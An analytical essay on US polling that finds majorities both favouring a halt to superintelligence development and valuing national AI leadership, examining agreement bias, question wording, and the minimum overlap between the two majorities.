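# Why the same publics want superintelligence halted and their country to lead in AI

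## The poll results and the argument that they contradict each other

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best human performance at almost all mental tasks. Several companies have said they intend to build it, and pollsters, most of them American, have begun to ask the public about the plan. Most people say development should stop, at least until there is proof that the result would be safe. Most also say it matters that their own country leads the world in AI, and the share who use AI tools keeps growing. At first sight, these findings seem to contradict each other.

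The most detailed evidence that people want a halt comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, commissioned the survey and published its own summary two weeks later, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

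Survey respondents read a short description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and then rated a list of reasons for and against developing it. They did the same for "superhuman AI", the survey's term for superintelligence. In the second description, they read that Meta and OpenAI had stated their intention to build such systems, that many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

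Two of the results are 64%, and they are easy to confuse. When the survey asked about advanced AI in general, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until it is proven safe. The pause was one of a list of policies that people could support or oppose separately, so nobody had to choose it over anything else.

The other 64% concerns superhuman AI alone and comes from a question that had respondents choose a position. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% wanted development to wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 16% were content with ordinary commercial development or wanted it as fast as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous. The 64% therefore combines people who reject superintelligence outright with people who would accept it on a condition. Expert-level AI met less resistance on the same question, with 17% saying it should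 never be developed and 40% wanting development to wait.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% of whom rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 43% of US adults considered this extremely or very important, while 22% considered it not too or not at all important. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults from March 2026, found that 51% use AI for research, up from 37%, and that 27% had never used AI tools, down from 33%.

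### Newer polls on superintelligence

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters that Bryson Gillette conducted at the end of September 2026, a year after the firm's first survey on the subject. The new poll defined superintelligent AI as a system that outperforms people at almost any task, including science, strategic planning and persuasion. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

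The 64% from 2025 and the 58% from 2026 are not directly comparable. The 2025 survey covered all adults, while the 2026 poll covered only registered voters. More importantly, the 2025 question let people choose to wait for proof of safety, while the 2026 figure is for opposition to companies building superintelligence at all. Someone who wants to wait could reasonably answer the 2026 question either way.

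Other polls from autumn 2026 found support in the same range when they asked about stopping, though they differed widely on what would be stopped. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Sanders's office said in September that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules, and direct the United States to pursue international agreements. In a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 adults, 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing (Teslo, 2026, *Building an unpopular world*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In October,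 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC again found 64%, this time for the view that AI is developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Majority support therefore seems fairly solid for "not now", but not for "never". In the 2025 survey, 30% chose outright refusal, and in the Blue Rose poll, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. The Sanders–Casar bill got 68%, but that question combined the permanent ban with the temporary pause, so we can't tell which of them people were supporting.

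### What a poll can and cannot show

Pollsters find respondents in roughly two ways. A probability panel recruits members at random, for instance from a list of postal addresses, so that nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster relies on selection and weighting to make them resemble the population. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability panel. YouGov (2026) describes its panel as opt-in. In 2025, Bryson Gillette reached respondents by text message and through a panel. It says they were all randomly selected, but does not name the panel or explain how its members joined.

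The margin of error covers only chance differences in who is sampled. For a result near one half it is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of interviews, which gives 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 people and 3.1 for 1,000. Weighting widens it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a "design effect" of 1.68, meaning that its weighted sample is only as precise as a simple random sample 1.68 times smaller, which raises its margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. Bryson Gillette's stated margin of ±2.2 points equals the unadjusted figure, so the true margin is probably somewhat larger. The difference is too small to cast doubt on a result of 64%, but it matters when comparing polls whose results are close. No margin of error accounts for volunteers who differ from everyone else or for a question that pushes people toward one answer.

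Wording can change a poll's result much more than sampling does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters that compared a ban on more powerful AI systems with two alternatives. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Both results are valid, and a headline writer could use the first to show that voters want a ban or the second to show that they don't.

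Sponsors can also influence what a poll appears to show without tampering with the numbers, because they choose the questions and which results to present first. The Future of Life Institute, which wants limits on advanced AI, asked about limits in its survey. RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, funded its study from operating income and philanthropic gifts. Its Technology and Security Policy Center ran the study, which asked about national leadership and China.

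### Two readings of the same public

RAND and the Future of Life Institute published within four days of each other in October 2025 and drew nearly opposite lessons.

RAND started from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which refers to the president's "vision of global AI dominance". It considered whether the public also sees AI as a contest the country must win, and answered "a resounding yes". It cited the 72% above, including the 37% who gave US leadership 10 out of 10, and a matching question on China, in which 38% rated their concern at 10 if China became the world leader. RAND concluded that Americans appear to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority.

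The Future of Life Institute saw "a clear disconnect" between the leading AI companies' mission and the public's wishes. It pointed out that the companies openly say they are racing, while only 5% of adults want expert-level or superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". It took the results as "a clear mandate" for policymakers and industry leaders to move cautiously, under independent oversight.

RAND and the institute each found a majority for what they asked about, but both drew conclusions that go further than their questions support. "Top national priority" implies a ranking, but RAND's respondents rated leadership by itself, so a person could give it a 10 and give a 10 to anything else as well. When the Associated Press and NORC asked about several aims for government, about 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the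 same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. The claim of a mandate has a similar weakness. In the institute's own survey, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The institute left that figure out of its summary, and RAND reported no question about pausing.

The choice between these readings matters in practice because both sides of the debate over slowing AI can cite a poll. Leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

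### The argument in six premises

Suppose that both organisations are right about the public. Then the public seems to be asking for two things that exclude each other, while paying little attention to its own objections when it opens a chatbot. To get from the polls to a real contradiction, though, takes six premises:

1. Most people want the development of superintelligence halted.
2. Most people want their country to lead in AI.
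3. Many of the same people want both.
4. Halting development means giving up the lead.
5. Using AI shows approval of its development.
6. The answers express settled opinions.

Premises 1 to 4 produce a conflict between two aims. Premise 5 adds a conflict between what people say and what they do, because a person who wants development halted and consults a chatbot every day would be condemning and endorsing the same thing. Without premise 6, either conflict might reflect only people's survey answers and not their opinions. Each of the usual explanations of the polls accepts some of these premises and denies others.

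Agreement bias is the tendency of some respondents to agree with or support whatever statement they read. If it is strong, the support for a pause partly reflects how pollsters ask, and premise 1 (that most people want a halt) is in doubt. Premise 2 is open to the same doubt wherever a question on leadership presents only the case for leading.

A second explanation takes the answers at face value and holds that they have different objects. "Superintelligence" may call to mind a machine beyond anyone's control, and "AI" a chatbot, a medical scanner or an industry with jobs in it. A country could then give up the machine and still be ahead in everything else, which contradicts premise 4, that halting means giving up the lead. Premise 5 suffers too, since fondness for a tool that exists would show nothing about a system that does not. (People may also use AI because an employer expects it, which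 is a separate reason to doubt that use is approval.)

People who think the preferences are conditional also dispute premise 4. On their view, what people want at home depends on what rival countries do. Most of the poll questions don't specify who would halt. If the United States stopped alone, it might well lose its place. But if every leading country stopped at the same level under an agreement with checks, their ranking could stay the same, and a person could consistently want both the halt and the lead.

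All of these explanations are compatible with premise 3, that many of the same people want both. Testing that premise requires counting the people who hold both views. The 64% and the 72% come from different samples, and the totals alone don't show how much the two majorities overlap.

The last explanation is that many respondents either had given superintelligence little or no thought before the poll and made up an answer on the spot, or hold their view so lightly that it doesn't affect what they do. If so, premise 6 is false. This would also undermine both the institute's mandate and RAND's alignment with the White House, because each depends on the answers being opinions that people would stand by.

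## Agreement bias and the form of the question

For decades, survey researchers have distrusted questions that people can answer just by agreeing. More than a hundred studies have found agreement bias, or acquiescence. The 64% support for pausing advanced AI came from a question of this kind. If agreement bias accounts for enough of that figure, there may be no real majority for a pause, and premise 1 (that most people want superintelligence halted) loses some of its support. There is a related doubt about premise 2 (that most people want their country to lead), although the questions behind it take a different form.

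### Why people agree, and how many do

Some people agree with survey statements because they are agreeable by temperament or think it rude to contradict. Others defer to a pollster who seems to know more than they do. The explanation most relevant to AI comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who argues that many respondents "satisfice", meaning they settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of working out what they think. Agreeing with a statement takes less effort than finding a reason to reject it, so people who are bored, tired or new to a subject tend to agree. Superintelligence is new to most people, so on this account many respondents should agree with poll statements about it without much thought.

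HuffPost recounts a classic demonstration from a book by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. In 1974, the General Social Survey, an American survey, asked a random half of its sample to agree or disagree that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than women, and 47.0% agreed. The other half was asked whether men, women or both equally were better suited. In that half, 33.1% chose men and 62.6% chose "equally". University of Michigan researchers repeated the comparison three times by 1976, and each time the agree/disagree version produced more support for the claim about men, by 6 to 13 percentage points.

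Agreement bias may not explain the whole gap. People who would say the sexes are equally suited should have disagreed with the original statement, but it didn't mention that position, and they may not have thought of it. Offering alternatives keeps people from simply agreeing, but it also gives them new ideas to consider.

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a similar test with one of Pew's regular values questions, on whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace. A choice between two statements gave a very different overall result from agree/disagree and changed how answers varied with education. According to Pew, less educated and less informed people agree more readily, especially when an interviewer is present. The Bryson Gillette and AI Policy Institute surveys both ran online, so politeness should matter less in them than it did in 1974, but inattention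 could well matter more.

Researchers can measure the bias more directly by giving opposite versions of a statement to random parts of a sample. Seth Hill and Molly Roberts did this for 53 questions in a study published in 2023. For example, they asked some people whether Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump and others whether he had not. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share accepting a claim would equal the share rejecting its opposite. On all but one of the questions, more people accepted the claim when that meant agreeing with the statement than when it meant disagreeing with the opposite statement.

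Most of those questions concerned facts and rumours, but a few resembled the policy questions in AI polls. For instance, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, while only 52% disagreed with the statement that they need not. (Some of that gap is probably confusion, since people easily misread negative statements.)

In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed one of these surveys and repeated it in August 2025 on two online panels. The two versions had originally differed by about 15 points on average. In the repeat, the gap was 12 points on the same platform, now owned by Cint, but only 5 on a higher-quality panel. In the original data, people who reported postgraduate degrees had seemed the most prone to agree, contrary to decades of research. That pattern disappeared on the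 better panel, and Cruz and colleagues concluded that inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced it.

Agree/disagree questions don't always produce majority agreement, even when the wording is slanted. YouGov asked people in Britain whether they agreed or disagreed with leaving the European Convention on Human Rights as a way to manage migration better. Most people have no strong view on the convention, and the statement gave them a reason to agree. Even so, 38% agreed and 41% disagreed.

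### Correcting the 64%

Suppose that a share *a* of respondents support whatever they read, and that everyone else answers sincerely. If *s* is the level of support among the sincere respondents, the poll will show *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. Rearranging gives

*s* = (observed − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The experiments with opposite statements give realistic values for *a*. Habitual agreers add *a* to a claim's apparent support when supporting it means agreeing with the statement, and add nothing when supporting it means disagreeing. The difference in apparent support between the two versions therefore equals *a*.

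If *a* is 5%, as in the better panel, an observed 64% becomes 62%. It becomes 60% if *a* is 10%, 59% if it is 12% and 58% if it is 15%. Support falls to 50% only when *a* reaches 28%, almost twice the largest average gap that Cruz and colleagues report. Higher figures are much harder to overturn. A result of 79%, for example, would remain a majority until 58% of the sample were people who agree with any statement.

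The formula assumes that habitual agreers would split the same way as everyone else if they stopped to think, but they might not. In the worst case, all of them would really oppose a pause, and the true figure would be the observed share minus *a*. HuffPost quotes Josh Pasek, then a graduate student at Stanford, applying this harsher correction to a poll of Republicans. He assumed that 10–20% of people agree with any statement and subtracted 15 points from every yes percentage. The same subtraction would reduce the 64% support for a pause to 49%.

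The pause survey allows a rough guess at how many habitual agreers actually favour restriction. The polling firm Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do and classed 15% of them as low in knowledge. When these respondents had to choose a position on superhuman AI, 49% said that it should never be developed or should wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. If habitual agreers resemble this group, about half of them favour restriction, and true support for a pause is around 56% even when *a* is 15%.

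This puts the effect of agreement bias at roughly 2 to 8 of the 64 points. The estimate also assumes that *a* is the same for every question and that nobody says no out of habit, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

### A list on which people could support everything

Among the approaches listed alongside the pause, "slow, heavily regulated" development had the most support, with 73% in favor and 12% opposed. About as many people supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. "Regulation like software" came third, with at least as much support as the pause, though it is presumably a lighter regime, since software makers don't usually need approval to release a product.

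Heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both. Taken literally, the two positions conflict, because a pause would stop the development that regulation would only slow.

That could be indiscriminate agreement, but it could also be sincere, because supporting a policy doesn't mean preferring it to every other policy. Someone who wants a pause might welcome heavy regulation as the next best thing, or might want the pause now and the regulation afterwards. The list measures which policies people find acceptable, and they can accept several.

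The low scorers are harder to defend in this way. Heavy regulation was their most popular approach and the pause came second, but 39% of them supported unrestricted development. Among people who said they work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both.

Some respondents who said they work in AI may not. Someone who clicks yes to everything may also click yes when asked about working in AI, and such false claims distort the results most when the trait is rare. Cruz and colleagues warn about this problem with small groups in low-quality panels. This survey therefore doesn't reliably show that people who build AI want it unrestricted.

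People who agree with everything also support unrestricted development, so at most 39% of the low scorers can be habitual agreers. The majority for a pause disappears if habitual agreers make up 28% of the whole sample. Even with the maximum share among low scorers, about 26% of everyone else would have to be habitual agreers to reach that level. That is about twice the rate on Cint and five times the rate on the better panel.

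Low scorers were no more likely than high scorers to accept any of the survey's twelve reasons for and against superhuman AI. This also counts against the idea that ignorance led people to agree, since low scorers should then have accepted more reasons on both sides. Among low scorers, 48% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers, and 54% called abundance a good reason to go ahead, compared with 71%. Low scorers may have been more cautious about giving an opinion, or some of them may have answered at random.

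### When people have to choose

Better evidence for premise 1 comes from the question that made people choose between positions on superhuman AI, where 64% chose "never" or "only once it is safe". Agreement bias can't have produced that majority, because the question didn't give people a statement to agree with.

The most knowledgeable respondents were also the most restrictive. Of the high scorers, 72% chose one of the two restrictive positions, compared with 64% of moderate scorers and 49% of low scorers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the majority consisted mainly of people who didn't know what to say. Even if we discounted every restrictive answer from low scorers, those from the other two groups would still make up 56% of the whole sample.

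Choice questions have their own weaknesses. Pew notes that people who fill in a survey themselves tend to pick options near the top of a list. If the restrictive positions came first, that tendency would have raised support for them. Respondents had also just rated reasons for and against superhuman AI, which may have affected their answers.

There is some evidence that support for restricting AI fits with people's other views, as it should if it is sincere. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning it, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. This negative relationship between trust and support emerged even though anyone who habitually agreed would have expressed both. It doesn't tell us whether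 habitual agreement also raised the overall level of support.

### How far the wording can move the result

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is useful because it put similar ideas to voters in several forms. The institute used opt-in panels from Cint and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Cruz and colleagues found that such weighting helps but is not enough.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Three questions presented a statement and had voters agree or disagree:

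- There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems (86% agreed).
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed (84%).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it (82% agreed and 8% disagreed).

Agreement was the cautious answer to every statement, so people who agreed out of habit would have looked like consistent supporters of control. Including a statement worded in the opposite direction would have helped show how many of them there were.

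The survey also had voters choose between pairs of policies. Under "no regulation", users would be fully responsible for illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" would require developers of the most advanced systems to adopt safety measures, including some to stop AI from evading human control. A "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

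Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Support for the ban dropped from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails, even though the ban's description was practically identical. Agreement bias can't explain this drop, because both questions asked people to choose between options. The institute also asked about banning new data centres in the respondent's community, and support for that ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

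The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for the ban looks more like a rejection of the unregulated option than a call for prohibition. That seems mostly right, but the comparison with guardrails was a hard one for the ban to win. The guardrails option assumed that companies could stop advanced AI from evading human control, which would be the main purpose of a ban, without anyone having to stop building. People who call for a pause until safety is proven often doubt that companies know how to keep AI under control. The ban also covered everything more powerful than today's systems, so voters could reject it and still want superintelligence halted.

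Other polls on a pause show smaller effects of wording. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 US adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. The question began by saying that "some experts" had proposed the idea, which may have encouraged people to defer to them. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found 51% support and 25% opposition for a pause on AI research, while YouGov's polls had found 58–61% support. Rethink Priorities suggested that its somewhat more neutral wording might explain the difference.

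The table below lists the main results. The last column applies the correction formula with *a* between 5% and 15%. It leaves out choice questions because they don't give respondents a statement to agree with.

| Proposal | Form of the question | Support | Corrected support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control (AI Policy Institute) | Agree or disagree | 82% | 79–81% |
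| Temporary pause until regulations are stronger (Verasight) | Support or oppose | 67% | 61–65% |
| Immediate pause until AI is proven safe (Bryson Gillette) | Support or oppose | 64% | 58–62% |
| Superhuman AI never, or only once it is confirmed safe (Bryson Gillette) | Choice of positions | 64% | – |
| Temporary ban, against no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | Choice of two | 63% | – |
| Temporary ban, against guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | Choice of two | 21% | – |

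Agreement bias alone cannot explain why 82% supported waiting until companies can show control but only 64% chose a restrictive position on superhuman AI, when the two questions were fairly similar. For the formula to turn 82% into 64%, half the sample would have to agree with anything, which is far too many. The samples and dates differ, but the content of the questions probably matters more. It is hard to object to companies showing that they can control a machine before they build it, and the statement mentioned no drawback to waiting and no competing aim.

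The average effect of agreement bias is small compared with the effect that mentioning a downside or changing the vocabulary can have. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A change of vocabulary can have an even larger effect. The polling newsletter Strength In Numbers found that the net result differed by 60 points between a question that framed an immigration policy as amnesty and one that framed it as a path to citizenship.

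Requiring a choice doesn't always reduce support, either. The institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. After reading arguments on both sides, 65% of voters supported a formal safety review before release when asked whether they supported or opposed it. When voters had to choose between a formal review and light-touch oversight, 68% chose the review. If agreement bias were strong, support should have been lower when voters had to choose. The order of the options doesn't seem to explain the result, because the published questionnaire listed the formal review second and people who fill in surveys themselves tend to favour the first option.

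These comparisons would be more convincing if we knew that different people had answered each version. The institute says it used split samples for some of its questions, but it doesn't identify them in the published results. People who answered several similar questions in a row may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

### The questions about leadership

The correction formula doesn't fit the evidence for premise 2, because RAND and Pew both asked how important US leadership in AI is and gave respondents no statement to agree with. A related problem remains, because a respondent in a hurry can rate everything highly. Such a respondent would have looked like a keen supporter of winning the race on both RAND's question about leadership and its matching question about China.

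In RAND's survey, 72% of respondents rated leadership at 6 or higher. By a rough calculation, 44% of the sample would have to be people who give any question a high rating before that share fell to half among everyone else. That seems unlikely, especially as people distinguished clearly between aims in the Associated Press and NORC poll. In the Bryson Gillette survey, low scorers were again less easily persuaded than high scorers. Among low scorers, 53% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of high scorers.

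The cutoff pollsters use to count an answer as support matters more here than agreement bias. RAND's 72% includes people who gave a rating of 6 out of 10, which is a low bar for calling something crucial. In Pew's poll, 43% considered leadership extremely or very important. That is less than a majority, though most of another 35% presumably attached some importance to it. Premise 2 is therefore true if "want" means attaching at least some importance to leadership, but doubtful if it means caring about it a lot.

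The AI Policy Institute also asked voters which of two goals mattered more in AI policy. Keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage won 71%, while giving developers the freedom to innovate won 17%. Agreement bias can't explain this majority, but the winning option combined two aims. Someone who cared only about keeping AI from hostile governments would have chosen it too, and voters had no option to prefer safety. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that did offer a careful approach as the alternative, and only 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

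## How many people must hold both views

The majority that wants superintelligence halted and the majority that wants its country to lead could consist largely of different people. In that case, the two groups would disagree with each other, but few people would be contradicting themselves. Premise 3 is that many of the same people want both. Pollsters seldom publish how many do, but the sizes of the two majorities limit what that number could be.

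### The smallest and largest possible overlap

Take 100 people, of whom 64 want a pause and 72 want their country to lead. That leaves 36 who don't want the pause and 28 who don't want the lead. Even if nobody belongs to both of these groups, they add up to only 64 people, so the other 36 must want both. In general, if shares *p* and *q* of a population hold two views, then

*p* + *q* − 100% ≤ share holding both ≤ the smaller of *p* and *q*

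If the left side is negative, the minimum is zero. At the maximum, everyone who holds the rarer view also holds the more common one. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. If wanting a pause makes a person neither more nor less likely to want their country to lead, the overlap is *p* × *q*, which is 46% in this example.

The 64% and 72% totals come from the Bryson Gillette and RAND surveys. The 36% is only an illustration, because the bounds hold only when both totals describe the same population at the same time. The useful polls are therefore those in which the same sample answered both questions.

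Gallup asked about both goals in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have given both answers, which is about three quarters of those who want the country to be ahead. If both shares were three points too high, the minimum would still be 53%.

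Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible if that meant sacrificing rules, and 11% were unsure. Even if all of the 9% wanted the United States to be ahead, they would be about one in nine of the people who wanted that.

### Rules are not a pause

Gallup's question was about rules and speed, and many people who would accept slower development don't want it to stop. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development in the same poll, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing it down. So at least 56% must have supported the standards without choosing to stop.

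Someone in Gallup's 59% may only want a supervised industry that moves more slowly and stays ahead. Those wishes are compatible, because a country can slow down and keep its lead if its rivals are far enough behind or slow down too. The survey also didn't cover which rules people had in mind, and some rules might hardly slow development at all.

Gallup and its partner surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers use, trust and training, but gives no new figures on rules or leadership. It reports that trust in AI is low and largely unchanged, and that people are less optimistic than in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs and the economy. These findings and Quinnipiac's 86% give little reason to think support for rules has fallen.

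### The overlap in surveys that asked about halting

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% supported an immediate pause and 59% called competition a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Between 23% and 59% of respondents must therefore have held both views.

However, people can accept a reason for something without wanting it. A smoker can call enjoyment a good reason to smoke and still want to quit. In the same survey, 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, so at least a quarter of the sample accepted both that reason and competition as a reason to develop it. They probably meant only that each side had a point.

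The overlap doesn't seem to come mainly from people who know little about AI. Among high scorers on the survey's knowledge questions, at least 37% must have both chosen a restrictive position on superhuman AI and accepted competition as a reason to develop it, compared with at least 2% of low scorers. The true shares could be closer together than these minimums, because up to 49% of low scorers could have done both.

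The June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) comes closer to the two aims in the argument. In that poll, 71% of voters prioritised keeping AI from enemies and maintaining the country's advantage, and 63% preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, so at least 34% must hold both views. The minimum rises to 53% if the 63% is replaced with the 82% who wanted companies to show control first, or to between 50% and 52% after correcting the 82% for agreement bias.

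Both minimums are less reliable than they appear, because the 71% comes from an option that combined two aims. The first minimum also falls to zero when guardrails are the alternative to the ban, since 21% and 71% add up to less than 100% and the two groups need not overlap.

| Survey | First view | Second view | Minimum holding both | If unrelated | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | US should have more advanced AI: 79% | 59% | 63% | 79% |
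| AI Policy Institute | Nothing smarter than humans until companies show control: 82% | Keep AI from enemies and maintain advantage: 71% | 53% | 58% | 71% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban, against no regulation: 63% | Same: 71% | 34% | 45% | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban, against guardrails: 21% | Same: 71% | 0% | 15% | 21% |
| Bryson Gillette | Immediate pause: 64% | Competition a good reason for superhuman AI: 59% | 23% | 38% | 59% |

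In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% met a more demanding standard, calling US leadership extremely or very important. Combined with the 64% for a pause, that implies a minimum overlap of only 7%. This minimum is unreliable because the two figures come from different samples, interviewed almost nine months apart, and a small error could easily reduce it to zero. The rough correction for agreement bias in the previous section lowers the 64% to about 56%, and since 56% and 43% add up to less than 100%, the two groups would not have to overlap at all. Counting everyone in Pew's poll who considered leadership at least somewhat important raises the second share to 77% and, with the uncorrected 64%, the minimum to 41%.

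A majority demonstrably holds both views when the first is support for safety rules, or for waiting until companies can show control. For an outright pause or ban, the minimum overlap is between a fifth and a third of the public under the more favourable question wordings. That is enough to call premise 3 true, since the premise is worded as "many" and not "most".

### How a public can be inconsistent when nobody in it is

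People who hold both views are inconsistent only if they also believe that a pause would make their country lose the lead. Counting these three opinions separately can make a public look inconsistent even when each person is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, which arises when a group decides several connected questions one at a time.

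Suppose the public consists of three equal groups, and everyone judges three statements: development should pause, the country should keep its lead, and a pause would end that lead.

| | Development should pause | The country should keep its lead | A pause would cost the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whole public | Yes, by two thirds | Yes, by two thirds | Yes, by two thirds |

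People in the first group might expect other countries to pause too. The second group would give up the lead for safety, and the third opposes a pause because it won't give up the lead. Each position makes sense, but a pollster who asked about the three statements separately would find a two-thirds majority for each, and no government could act on all three at once.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that majority voting shares this problem with every method that accepts any consistent set of opinions, gives each person's opinions equal weight and applies the same rule to each statement. No such method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group. Polls that report one percentage per question therefore can't either.

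The minimum overlap can also be calculated for three views. If shares *p*, *q* and *r* hold them, at least *p* + *q* + *r* − 200% must hold all three. In the example, two thirds hold each view, so the shares add up to exactly 200% and it is possible that nobody holds all three.

Gallup's two shares add up to 159%. Unless more than 41% of adults also believe that slower development means losing the lead, it is possible that nobody holds all three views. For the 64% and 72% in the Bryson Gillette and RAND surveys, that threshold would be 64% if both surveys described the same population.

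Vigers and Lall report no question about the downsides of slower development. They do report that 12% thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 34% that it was keeping pace and 22% that it was falling behind, while 32% were unsure. People who don't know where their country stands are unlikely to have a firm view on whether safety rules would change its position.

The example of the three groups can't fully explain Gallup's results. Gallup found that 79% of respondents called leadership important, so at most 21% could have been like the second group, which wants caution and doesn't care about the lead. Since 80% wanted to keep the rules, at most 20% could have been like the third group. At least 59% therefore wanted both, and each of them must either doubt that the two conflict or have not resolved the conflict.

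People can have conflicting wishes without being irrational. Someone can want a large garden and a short commute, know that the two are hard to combine, and still answer truthfully when asked about each. They would be inconsistent only if they insisted on having both. Many people seem willing to give up one of their wishes about AI, since Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead.

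The dilemma can explain more in the case of a pause. Based on the Bryson Gillette figures, only 23% of adults must hold both views, so up to 77% could hold just one or neither.

### Who holds each view

The overlap is probably not near its minimum, because older people are more likely both to value US leadership in AI and to be cautious about superintelligence. In Pew's poll, 56% of people aged 65 and over considered US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Bryson Gillette found that the 64% who would never develop superhuman AI, or would wait, were older than adults overall, while the 16% who were content for companies to go ahead were younger.

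AIPI (2026) published results by age for both views in its June 2026 poll. The ban in these results is the temporary one, and the alternative was no regulation.

| Age | Prefer the ban | Prioritise keeping AI from enemies and maintaining advantage | Minimum holding both | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 64% | 54% | 18% | 54% |
| 35–49 | 53% | 66% | 19% | 53% |
| 50–64 | 61% | 72% | 33% | 61% |
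| 65 and over | 74% | 87% | 61% | 74% |

Among the oldest voters, a majority must hold both views. The sample included 306 of them, so the margins of error are roughly 5 points for the first share and 4 for the second, before any adjustment for weighting. After subtracting both margins, the minimum overlap is still about 52%. However, support for the ban doesn't rise steadily with age, since voters under 35 favored it more than those aged 35 to 64.

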